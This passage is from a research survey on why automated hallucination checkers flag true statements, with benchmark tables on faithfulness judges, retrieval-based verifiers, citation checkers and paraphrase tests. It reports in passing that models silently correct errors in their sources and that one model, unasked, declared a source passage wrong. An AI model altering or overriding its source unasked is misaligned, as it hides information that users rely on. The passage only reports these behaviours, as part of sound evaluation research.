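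GPT-5-mini judged both versions with the faithfulness prompt. It flagged 73 of the 138 full answers (52.9%) and 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). After the additions were removed, 45 answers were no longer flagged and only four were newly flagged, so the additions caused over half of the false flags in this sample. They may have caused more, because the people who checked the edits did not look for leftover elaboration, and some of the 28 answers flagged both times may still have contained it.

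The deleted text included disclaimers and advice as well as factual details. One answer began by saying that the model was a neutral assistant with no personal opinions, and another suggested consulting a professional dog trainer. A short reference doesn't support such remarks either, so a strict judge can flag them even though they contain almost nothing that could be false.

### Reasons to flag true additions anyway

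Valjakka and colleagues limit their criticism to open questions with short reference answers. They accept that faithfulness is often the right criterion for summaries and for answers generated from retrieved documents.

A true detail that the reference does not mention can still be an error in a summary, mainly because people read a summary as a report of what the document contains. If a witness described "a red car", a summary that reads "a red Toyota" misreports the statement, even if the car was a Toyota.

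A company that must be able to account for every sentence may also have a practical reason to want every untraceable detail flagged and to leave the decision to a person. A reader can check a detail against its source in seconds, but has to research one that has no source, because the text alone doesn't show whether it is true or invented.

The case on the other side is that readers often like the additions. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, built this idea into a benchmark of summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in 660 summaries by ten models and sorted them into three classes:

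- Unwanted hallucinations contradict the source, or add something that is neither supported, nor inferable, nor true.
- Benign hallucinations go beyond the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them and a reader would accept or welcome them.
- Questionable cases are those on which people may reasonably differ about whether there is a hallucination at all.

In one benign example, the source lists the director and writers of *Finding Dory*, and the summary calls it a film. In another, "President Biden" in the source becomes "Joe Biden" in the summary. Few users would want a checker to flag either. Besides true additions like these, the benign class includes conclusions that a reader could draw from the source, such as calling a university's student body diverse after reading figures on where its students come from.

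Annotators don't always agree on which additions are benign. One source reports 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary describes them as cases of a disease, and the benchmark labels this an unwanted addition because the source never mentions a disease. But the figures are clearly from the Covid-19 outbreak, so the addition is true and should be labeled benign under the benchmark's definitions.

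The agreement figures show the same pattern. Bao and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.748 for distinguishing consistent summaries from those with unwanted content. It fell to 0.679 when benign cases were grouped with the consistent ones, and to 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third class. These figures were also calculated after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before that, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

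### How benign cases change a ranking

Whether a true addition counts as an error also affects which models look reliable. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label it received and computed three hallucination rates for each model. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% (1) | 52.5% (1) | 65.6% (2) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3% (2) | 54.1% (2) | 62.3% (1) |
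| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% (3) | 55.7% (3) | 67.2% (4) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% (4) | 62.3% (5) | 83.6% (7) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.5% (5) | 59.0% (4) | 65.6% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% (6) | 70.5% (6) | 80.3% (6) |
| Phi-3 mini | 63.9% (7) | 73.8% (7) | 78.7% (5) |
| Mistral 7B | 68.9% (8) | 78.7% (9) | 85.2% (9) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5% (9) | 75.4% (8) | 83.6% (7) |
| Command R | 73.8% (10) | 83.6% (10) | 93.4% (10) |

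Claude 3.5 Sonnet drops from fourth place to seventh across the table. Counting benign cases as errors accounts for the drop from fifth to seventh, where it ties with Qwen2.5 7B, although Qwen produced unwanted content far more often. A strict checker would rate the two models as equally unreliable, but a user who doesn't mind true additions would find Claude much better. GPT-3.5 Turbo also overtakes GPT-4o for first place, but this means less because each rate is based on only about sixty summaries. The rates are also much higher than in ordinary use, since the researchers picked source texts whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about.

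The benchmark's makers have changed how they treat benign summaries, whose added details are true. In 2024 they grouped these with consistent summaries when scoring detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left both benign and questionable summaries out of the main score as too ambiguous. Its checker, FaithJudge, is given nine other summaries of the same article with human annotations before it judges the tenth. It still flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries (40%), against 13% of the consistent ones. When it could also answer "benign", it used that label for only 10 of the 84, and called 51 consistent and 23 unwanted.

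### Asking about faithfulness and truth at once

If one label can't show both whether a summary is faithful to its source and whether it is factually accurate, the obvious remedy is to ask for two labels. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can give both. It uses 1,336 news summaries, some with true descriptions inserted after names, some with false ones, and some with no insertion. In a summary about a court case in Belfast, for example, the true description is "a city of the United Kingdom" and the false one is "a city in America". The model had to judge separately whether each summary was faithful to the article and whether it was factually accurate. For a summary with a true addition, the correct answers were therefore "unfaithful" and "factual".

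| GPT-4o's prompt | Right on true additions | Right on false additions | Right on summaries with no insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41% | 95% | 51% |
| With three worked examples | 47% | 89% | 48% |
| Step by step | 22% | 94% | 73% |

GPT-4o recognised nearly all the false additions but fewer than half of the true ones. To see why, the researchers read 30 of its errors on true additions under the step-by-step prompt. In 19, it labelled the summary entirely faithful, either because the added fact was part of its background knowledge or because it treated the fact as part of the article. The same leniency made GPT-4o miss true additions in the FINAL benchmark. In 9 cases, it called the addition false for lack of evidence. In the last 2, it did not stay consistent with its own reasoning.

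Both errors can occur on the same text. One summary describes Scotland as a "home nation of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o labeled the summary neither faithful nor factual. With the step-by-step prompt, it called the phrase factual but irrelevant, then labeled the summary faithful as well.

Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. With the plain prompt, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was right on 41% of the true additions, and the 72-billion-parameter version on 18%. Qi and colleagues attribute the errors to the models' own knowledge. That fits the results, since a larger model has learned more of the added facts and so has more chances to accept them by mistake.

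Weaknesses in the dataset make the figures less reliable. The false descriptions were taken at random from other things, so many were probably absurd and easy to catch. The dataset may also partly explain the low scores on summaries with no insertion. The researchers made some of these by deleting only the false parts from summaries with known errors, which could have left older true additions in place. If so, some of GPT-4o's apparent false flags there were correct. The models date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how well the judges of late 2026 can distinguish the two questions.

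### True corrections of a wrong source

The case is harder when the source itself is wrong. A teacher asks a model to summarise a student's essay, which describes Confucius as a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. This is true, but it hides the student's mistake from the teacher. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Harmful Factuality* to define harmful factuality hallucination, in which a model silently replaces an error in its source with the truth.

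A true correction differs from a true addition because the source contradicts it rather than omitting it, so the correctness prompt's rule about absence doesn't protect it. The summary fails both of Valjakka and colleagues' formulas, as does the answer "Paris" when checked against a document that puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars. Only a checker that tests statements against the world, without deferring to the source, would pass the summary. FaithBench's classes don't settle how to label the correction, which is unwanted because it contradicts the source but could also be benign because world knowledge supports it.

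Li and colleagues measured how often models do this by planting errors in 1,000 texts from Wikipedia. In one method, a language model replaced a name with another of the same type, such as Albert Einstein with Isaac Newton. In the other, they added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a name inside a language model and took the nearest word, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr". Eight models from OpenAI and Meta then summarised the texts, rephrased them or answered questions about them. If the output contained the original name and not the planted one, the researchers counted it as a harmful correction.

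They found the behaviour in all the tasks. It was more common in larger models, probably because these models recognise more of the planted errors. A simple instruction roughly halved it. The count depends only on which names appear, so it can't always separate good conduct from bad. A summary that reported the student's claim and then pointed out the mistake would be the best one for the teacher, but because it contains both names, it would be put in a separate class along with summaries that merely mixed the two up.

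A checker that compares the summary with the essay is right to flag the silent correction. But if the flag reads only "factual error" and points at the words "Chinese philosopher", the teacher will reasonably think the flag is mistaken. The checker has to explain that the summary differs from the essay and that the essay appears to be wrong.

Models can also correct sources that contain no mistake. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage about the drummer Brad Wilk, who co-founded Rage Against the Machine. The passage shortens the band's name to "Rage", then describes a German heavy metal band whose full name is Rage. Mistral 7B treated the two as one band. Although nobody had asked it to check the passage, it wrote in its summary that the passage was incorrect and that Rage Against the Machine was American, which the passage had never denied.

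## True claims checked against missing, partial or outdated evidence

A checker can apply the right criterion and still flag a true claim because it receives too little of the evidence. A medical guideline may run to a hundred pages, but the checker usually receives only a few passages that a search program selected. Let $R$ be all the text that counts as evidence and $E$ the part that the checker receives. If $R$ supports a claim $c$ ($R\models c$) but $E$ does not ($E\not\models c$), a checker that treats missing support as an error will flag $c$ by mistake. The flag is wrong even if the criterion is only faithfulness to the source, because the full source supports the claim.

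The search for the evidence $E$ can miss the right passage, or a program can cut the passage off before the relevant sentence. The fact may be in a valid source that $E$ doesn't include. $E$ may also come from a different edition, which can contradict a claim that the right edition supports. A checker that relies on what it learned in training has no information about later events.

### An audit of 606 flags in cardiology

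Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, counted how often several of these problems occur in one system. For evidence, they turned four guidelines that the European Society of Cardiology (ESC) published between 2021 and 2025 into 627 records of prose, tables and figures, and checked the tables and figures by hand. They prepared 160 questions, 100 about individual patients and 60 about specific facts such as a treatment threshold. An internist reviewed every question.

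GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, split the answer into atomic claims. For each general medical claim, a search program found the five passages closest in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini then used only those passages to label the claim "supported", "refuted" or "unverifiable", and only "refuted" counts as a flag here. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, which sometimes made a correct claim wrong.

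The researchers ran every question three times under each of four search settings and audited all 606 flags from the first round of checking. Several flags often concerned the same claim, so the 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims.

| Audit result | Flags | Share of flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real error: the guidelines contradict the claim | 284 | 47% | 59 |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 | 39% | 75 |
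| Correct by another source, with no direct contradiction in the guidelines | 50 | 8% | 18 |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different edition | 37 | 6% | 8 |

Fewer than half of the flags marked real errors. The share falls to 37% if each claim is counted once, because real errors received nearly five flags each on average and verifier errors about three.

Missing evidence alone should not have caused any of these flags. The prompt instructed the model to answer "refuted" only when a passage clearly contradicted the claim, and "unverifiable" when the passages held too little evidence. In the 235 verifier errors and the 50 claims that another source confirms, GPT-4.1-mini therefore reported a contradiction that did not exist. Masimov and colleagues point out that the task is demanding because the model has to work out whether a passage concerns the same patients as the claim, and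 whether different units or wording mean the same thing. A passage on a related topic can be more harmful than no passage, since it gives the checker a number that doesn't match the claim.

The 37 version mismatches are false flags only for some purposes. A claim that repeats a threshold from an earlier edition agrees with a real guideline, but a doctor who wants current advice needs to know that the threshold has changed. Counting these flags as correct would raise the overall precision from 47% to 53%.

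Precision may also be somewhat higher than the audit suggests. Because the internist checked only the candidates for real errors, the review could lower the number of real errors but not raise it. It moved three claims to the class for claims that another source confirms. A stronger second judge also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit had labelled verifier errors. GPT-4.1-mini is a small model from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best checkers of late 2026 would perform.

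### Finer passages and narrower searches

The four search settings differed in passage size and in where the program searched. The simplest kept each record whole, so a passage could be an entire table of recommendations. The other three made each recommendation a separate passage. Two of these also limited the search, either to the guideline the question was about or to the relevant section of it.

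| Search setting | Flags | Real errors | Other flags | Precision | Distinct real errors found (of 59) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 141 | 63 | 78 | 44.7% | 42 |
| Finer passages | 154 | 72 | 82 | 46.8% | 42 |
| Finer passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 86 | 45.2% | 43 |
| Finer passages, right guideline and section | 154 | 78 | 76 | 50.6% | 47 |

Using finer passages added nine correct flags and four mistaken ones, so precision barely changed. Limiting the search to the right guideline made no useful difference, but limiting it by section as well produced ten fewer mistaken flags and seven more correct ones. Masimov and colleagues think the section limit removes passages that match the claim's wording but belong to another context. For example, the threshold for operating on one heart valve might seem to contradict the threshold for another.

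That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. A difference of six points between two sets of about 150 flags, many of them repeats, could easily be chance. The section limit also used labels showing which section each question was written from, and a real system may not have these labels.

Better searching would not remove all the false flags. Of the 55 distinct claims flagged under all four search settings, 31 were real errors, but the verifier was wrong about 18. Of 50 claims flagged under only one setting, just 13 were real errors. Flags that recur across search settings are therefore much more reliable.

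### Passages cut short

Even when the search finds the right passage, the checker may not see the sentence that matters. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, reports a case that went unnoticed for months. Two systems had answered 13 questions about 24 research papers, one by retrieving passages from the papers and the other by browsing a wiki that a language model had compiled from them. In May 2026, GPT-5.4 judged whether each claim in the answers followed from the passages cited for it.

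The scoring script cut every cited passage to its first 1,500 characters. The wiki excerpts were about 430 characters long, so they lost nothing. The passages from the papers were about 2,500 characters long, and the cut affected 128 of the retrieval system's 132 cited claims. In September, Cochran rescored the same claims with the same prompt and model.

| Claims and evidence | Supported | Unsupported | Verdicts changed from first run |
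|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval system, first run, cut passages | 18.9% | 34.1% | – |
| Retrieval system, rerun, cut passages | 22.7% | 36.4% | 19 of 132 |
| Retrieval system, rerun, full passages | 53.8% | 12.1% | 57 of 132 |
| Wiki, first run | 40.2% | 6.2% | – |
| Wiki, rerun | 41.5% | 7.1% | 24 of 241 |

The remaining claims were "partial" or, rarely, "contradicted". Rerunning the check with the cut passages changed some verdicts by chance, and restoring the full text changed three times as many. With the cut passages, the wiki's claims had seemed twice as likely to be supported as the retrieval system's, but with the full passages the retrieval system's claims were supported more often.

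A comparison with human labels exposed the mistake. Two annotators read 100 of the claims with the full passages. Both found support for 14 of the retrieval system's claims that GPT-5.4 had called unsupported. All 14 had passages longer than the limit, and in 13 cases some of the claim's key terms appeared only after the cut. With the full text, GPT-5.4 called 10 of them supported and 4 partial. The problem was not visible in the original verdicts, because the label "unsupported" is the same whether the source lacks the fact or the script has removed it.

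Cochran also describes a case where GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged a contradiction. An answer gave a hazard ratio (a comparison of how fast events occur in two groups) of 1.38, and GPT-5.4 reported that the cited table gave 1.37. The table contained both numbers, one for a broad definition of serious heart events and one for a narrower one, and the answer had reported each correctly. Mistakes like this could account for many of the verifier errors in the cardiology audit, where the guidelines contain many similar numbers.

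### Replaced and updated documents

A checker of claims about laws, guidelines or technical standards also has to know which version was in force on a given date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. A new RFC may replace an older one entirely or update only part of it, and the official index records which.

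Each test item asked which document specified a topic on a given date, and supplied an answer that cited one RFC. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of an older and a newer RFC, with no sentence stating that one replaced the other. In 48 items the answer correctly cited the older RFC, which the newer one had only updated, and in another 48 it correctly cited the newer RFC, which had replaced the older one.

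| Judge | Valid older RFC flagged as out of date, texts only | The same, with a correct index entry | Current RFC cited, but the judge raised some objection, texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 19 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 10 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 22 of 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 48 | 4 of 48 | 19 of 48 |

All the older RFCs that the judges wrongly flagged had nearly the same title as the newer one. The judges apparently assumed from the similar titles that the newer RFC had replaced the older one, which is often a good guess with RFCs. Some of these flags are defensible. For example, all four judges flagged RFC 6810 after RFC 8210 introduced a new version of the same protocol. The index lists the older document as still in force, but someone asking which document specifies the protocol might well want the newer one.

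The judges took dates into account. When the question was about a date before the replacement existed, three of the four never flagged the older RFC as out of date, and Claude flagged it in 3 of 48 cases. In a pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters had flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date.

The last column shows a bigger problem, with objections to between a fifth and nearly half of the correct answers. Almost none of these objections were about whether the document was current. Shah and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the objections arose because the question named the old document's title while the answer cited the new document.

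A correct index entry removed most of the false flags in the second column, but the judges also relied on the index when it was wrong. After the researchers deleted half of the replacements from the index, Gemini caught only 1 of the 24 affected errors, compared with 23 when it had only the texts. Warning Gemini that the index was incomplete raised the number to 22, but all six of its false flags on valid older documents returned.

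### Real references flagged as fabricated

Language models sometimes invent academic references, and conferences have begun to screen submissions for fake ones. The organisers of ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, ran an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but reported that the checker had a significant false positive rate. Wrongly flagging a real reference is serious because it amounts to accusing the author of fabrication.

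*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how often citation checkers flag real references. Its main test set has 1,119 references, some real and some fabricated or altered. Nearly all of the real ones are to machine learning papers from 2021 to 2023. Twelve language models judged each reference from memory, with no database. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% of the bad references but flagged just 5% of the real ones. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad references and flagged 70% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer to a useful balance, catching 92% and flagging 16%.

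Even a 16% false positive rate makes most flags wrong when fabrications are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted references are fabricated, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would catch about 18 of them and flag about 158 of the 980 real ones, so roughly nine flags in ten would be false. In a smaller test, changing only the prompt's wording moved a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

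In this test, letting GPT-5.1 search three bibliographic databases raised the share of bad references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real references it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although no database is complete and a real paper is often missing from at least one of the three.

How the models used the lookups matters more than the lookups themselves. Kim and colleagues also tested bibtex-updater, a rule-based program that compares references with databases. It flagged 5% of the real references on its own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 13% without tools in a May 2026 run, but 43% when it could call bibtex-updater. The 5% probably understates the program's error rate, since the researchers developed the program and the benchmark together.

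### Events after training

A model that judges from memory has an extra problem with recent facts, because it cannot have learned about anything that happened after its training data ends. Kim and colleagues tested this with 300 real references from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Real references flagged, 2021–2023 | Real references flagged, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.6% | 76.3% |
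| Mistral Large | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% |

The difference is clearer by publication year. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 56.2% of the real references from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose data runs to August 2025, flagged 28.0% and 56.8%, respectively. The later cutoff helped, but GPT-5.4 still flagged more than a quarter of the 2024 papers, which came out well before its data ends. A model can fail to recall a paper that is old enough to be in its training data, or even one that is in it.

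The two Claude models flagged no more of the recent references than of the old ones. They might have remembered the recent papers, or they might not have treated unfamiliar papers as fake. To test this, Kim and colleagues gave three models the titles and years of 150 real papers and asked who wrote them. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the papers, and flagged 92% of them when it acted as a checker. Claude Opus 4.7 recalled 29% and accepted 84% of those it couldn't recall, so memory explains only a small part of its low flagging rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recalled 10% and accepted half of those it couldn't recall. This isn't conclusive, because a model that can't name a paper's authors may still recognize the full reference.

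The researchers also added a reminder to the prompt that the training data has an end date, with an instruction to answer "uncertain" if a reference might be too recent or if the model could not recall the paper. GPT-5.1 then made no false flags on recent references, but only because it answered "uncertain" for 94% of the recent entries. It gave the same answer for 53% of the old ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more selective, answering "uncertain" for 49% of the recent entries and 9% of the old ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash largely ignored the reminder and still flagged 47% of the recent real references.

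Models can also reject true claims about recent news. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web so why don't they* reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," when asked about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, hours after the US raid in January 2026. The magazine Wired called this expected behaviour for a model whose training data ended in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed, because a fixed cutoff should produce the same outdated answer every time and its own tests did not show that. The chatbot may have searched the web for some requests and relied on its training data for others.

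*RealFactBench* (2025) provides broader but weaker evidence. GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims was 70.07% for claims from before 2024 and 48.74% for the most recent ones. Accuracy here counts both false flags and missed errors as mistakes, and the recent claims may have been harder to check.

### Detectors that use no source

Some detectors neither look anything up nor ask a model for a verdict. They use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word as it reads a text, on the theory that a model is less certain where a text is wrong. The simplest score for the $i$-th token $x_i$ is

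$$-\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ is all the text before it. The score is low for a predictable token (0.7 if the probability is one half) and high for a surprising one (4.6 if it is one in a hundred). But a surprising word can be correct. After "He was born in", the name of a small town is improbable even if the person was born there.

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, tested five uncertainty scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. They divided the text into 18,785 short units, such as a name, a date or a single word, and labelled 15% of them wrong. The table gives the results using probabilities from Llama 3 8B. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, shows how many of the 85 correct units in a 100-unit text each score would flag.

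| Score | What it measures | Precision | Recall | Correct units flagged, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How improbable the token is | 18% | 74% | about 51 |
| Entropy | How widely the model's probability is spread over possible tokens | 17% | 86% | about 63 |
| CCP | Improbability, disregarding alternatives that mean the same | 15% | 100% | about 85 |
| SAR | Improbability, weighted by the token's importance to the sentence | 26% | 51% | about 22 |
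| Focus | Improbability and entropy of keywords, plus suspicion carried over from earlier words | 38% | 66% | about 16 |

A detector that flagged every unit would have 15% precision, and CCP flagged essentially every unit. These figures are also favourable, because the researchers chose each threshold to give the best balance of precision and recall on the same data.

Focus did best, partly because it skips words such as "is" and "to". But it assigned high uncertainty to names whether or not they were right, and in one biography it flagged "American" and "A Bronx Tale", which were both correct. It also carries uncertainty forward, so a correct word can look suspect because of an earlier one. The likelihood score tended to flag the opening words of sentences, where many continuations are possible, although the wrong units were mostly in the middle or at the end.

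Correct technical terms should be at similar risk, because they are rare in ordinary text and a model often assigns them a low probability. Using a larger model doesn't seem to solve this. Yeh and colleagues compared a smaller and a larger model from each of six families, and in most families the larger one was hardly better at distinguishing correct from incorrect content.

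## Rewording mistaken for a change of meaning

A checker with all the right evidence can still flag a correct statement because it is worded differently from the source, as with the overly literal flag on "spacecraft" in the FINAL benchmark. An invented notice about a heating grant serves as the source here: "Households with an income below £15,400 qualify for the grant, and no others do. Last winter, 2,052 households received it." Every rewording in the table is faithful to this notice.

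| Change | Rewording | What may prompt a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | "Only households with incomes under £15,400 are eligible." | The notice does not contain the word "eligible". |
| Reversed polarity | "Households with an income of £15,400 or more do not qualify." | "Do not qualify" looks like the opposite of "qualify". |
| Rounding | "About 2,000 households received the grant last winter." | The notice has 2,052. |
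| Compression | "Last winter, 2,052 households received the grant, which is limited to incomes below £15,400." | No single sentence in the notice supports the whole claim. |

### The rewriting test

To find out whether wording causes false flags, researchers rewrite a text without changing its meaning and run the checker on both versions. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) write the rule as $f(x_1)=f(x_2)$, where $x_2$ is a paraphrase of $x_1$ and $f$ is the model's verdict. Researchers don't need to know the right verdict to run this test, because two different verdicts on the same meaning can't both be right.

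If the original text is known to be correct, a new flag on the rewritten version is false. Otherwise, the checker may instead accept an inference it had correctly rejected. In one of Cho and colleagues' cases, GPT-4 first judged correctly that a text about a man playing did not show that he was performing, since he could have been at home. After a paraphrase, it judged that the text did show this. The test also can't expose a checker that wrongly flags both versions.

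Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested programs that score summaries for consistency with a source. They started with summaries that contained errors, each paired with a version that a person had minimally corrected. GPT-4 then paraphrased, simplified or otherwise reworded the summaries. A good score should rise after the correction and stay the same after the rewording, but some scores changed more after the rewording than after the correction.

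Scores from two specialised models, MiniCheck and UniEval, changed sharply when summaries were reworded with negation that kept the meaning the same. One summary stated that the author "mistakenly believed" their ACT test was on a certain day. The reworded version said the author did not realise that the test was not on the day they thought, and rewrites like this often lowered the score. Scores from GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers prompted to rate consistency, changed much less. Since the summaries already contained errors, these results show that the scores are unstable, but they don't give a rate of false flags on correct text.

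Adding harmless words could also make an error harder to detect. MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has a "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49 when the researchers added the words "The document discusses". They chose that example because the change was large, but adding stock phrases to summaries typically raised the scores of the vulnerable metrics by 0.1 to 0.15.

### A stress test on long documents

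Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, extended the method to 711 human-written summaries: 260 of science fiction stories, 351 of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, and 100 that each covered several computer science papers. GPT-4o altered every summary in seven separate ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, replacing words with synonyms, reducing its vocabulary, introducing equivalent negations, compressing it, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. Inserting a source sentence isn't rewording, but it shouldn't create an error.

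The six metrics are specialised scoring models, not general chatbots. BARTScore estimates how likely a language model would be to produce the summary from the source. SummaC-ZS and SummaC-Conv estimate whether the source entails it. AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval are models trained to score texts. Most of these can't read a long document at once, so a search program finds the $K$ passages most similar to each summary sentence $s_j$. The metric $M$ scores the sentence against each passage $d_{j,k}$, and the best score counts:

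$$\text{score}(s_j)=\max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}} M(s_j,d_{j,k})$$

The summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. Rewording a sentence can change which passages the search finds, so a lower score may come from the search rather than the metric. MiniCheck avoids this problem because it can process the full document, which may partly explain why its scores were so steady.

The table gives the average scores for the legal summaries, where a higher score means greater consistency with the source.

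| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Simplified | Compressed | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

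Reducing the vocabulary had little effect except on BARTScore, which fell to 0.10. Inserting a source sentence lowered MiniCheck's score to 0.78 and raised all the others. On the stories and the scientific papers, MiniCheck's average moved by at most 0.03 under any rewording except negation. Negation cut it from 0.56 to 0.30 on the stories and from 0.32 to 0.19 on the papers.

A small change in an average can hide large changes in individual scores, because rises and falls cancel out. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also averaged the size of each change regardless of direction. By this measure, scores were least stable on the legal summaries, where AlignScore changed most. They were most stable on the scientific summaries, probably because several papers repeat the same facts.

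Some metrics were unreliable before any rewording. AlignScore gave the original story summaries an average of only 0.18, although people had written them carefully. A checker that flagged every sentence below 0.5 would probably flag most sentences in those summaries.

### Whether the rewriting kept the meaning

The main objection to the test is that the model rewriting a text may change its meaning, in which case the flag is correct. Mujahid and colleagues used a natural language inference model, rather than human reviewers, to compare each sentence of GPT-4o's rewrites with the original summary and count contradictions. The average contradiction rate was 5.2% or lower for every kind of rewriting except negation, where it was between 54% and 68%.

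They argue that this is expected because GPT-4o could spread the negations over a whole summary, making single sentences look contradictory while preserving the overall meaning. Their published example doesn't support that. In the original, certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from large datasets. In the "equivalent" version they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics", and nothing later in the text restores the lost fact, so a checker should flag that sentence. The low scores from MiniCheck and UniEval on negated text therefore include an unknown number of correct detections along with any false alarms.

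The other results are more trustworthy. In the legal summaries, only 0.4% of the paraphrased sentences contradicted the original, so a change of meaning can hardly explain AlignScore's fall from 0.52 to 0.38. But the check counted only contradictions, so it would have missed a new claim that the original neither supported nor contradicted.

Cho and colleagues read 937 apparent failures from their own tests on several language tasks and found that only about 60% were real. Most of the others came from the limits of the method. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a later article about that work, mentions paraphrases that shift the meaning and pairs of different outputs that are both acceptable.

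### Results for general language models

In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 11 open-weight models that read both text and images. The models checked claims from scientific papers against a table or figure. Each claim came with one image that supported it and an altered image that refuted it. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the claims in five styles, such as corrected grammar, a persuasive tone or a cautious tone, and made two more versions by inserting a single word. The researchers ran every check ten times and took the majority verdict.

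Rewording barely changed most models' accuracy. On claims with supporting evidence, it changed Gemma 4 31B's verdict in 2.4% to 6.1% of cases, depending on the type of rewording, and Qwen3-VL-32B's in 6.0% to 10.7%. These figures include claims that a model first flagged and then accepted, so rewording caused false flags in a smaller share of cases. Tone had a small but consistent effect. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted the supported claims in 78% of runs on average, compared with 72% when the wording was persuasive and 83% when it was cautious. Cautious wording also made it accept more refuted claims.

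Two of the most extreme cases, both from Qwen3-VL-8B, show how hard the results are to interpret. In all ten runs, Qwen rejected a correct but clumsily worded claim about bacteria in clinical samples. It accepted a clearer version in nine. Qwen also accepted, in nine runs, a correct claim that a model "excelled" at writing tasks, but it rejected the persuasive version in every run. That version said the model attained "peak performance", which is a stronger claim, so the rejections may have been right.

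Four researchers checked for such changes by comparing samples of the rewrites with the originals, and they judged that the meaning had survived in 81.8% of their comparisons. The strictest found a change in about a third of cases and the most lenient in about one in twenty. For doubtful cases, their guidelines suggested asking whether any evidence could support one version of the claim but not the other. By this test, "approximately 20% better" differs in meaning from "20% better".

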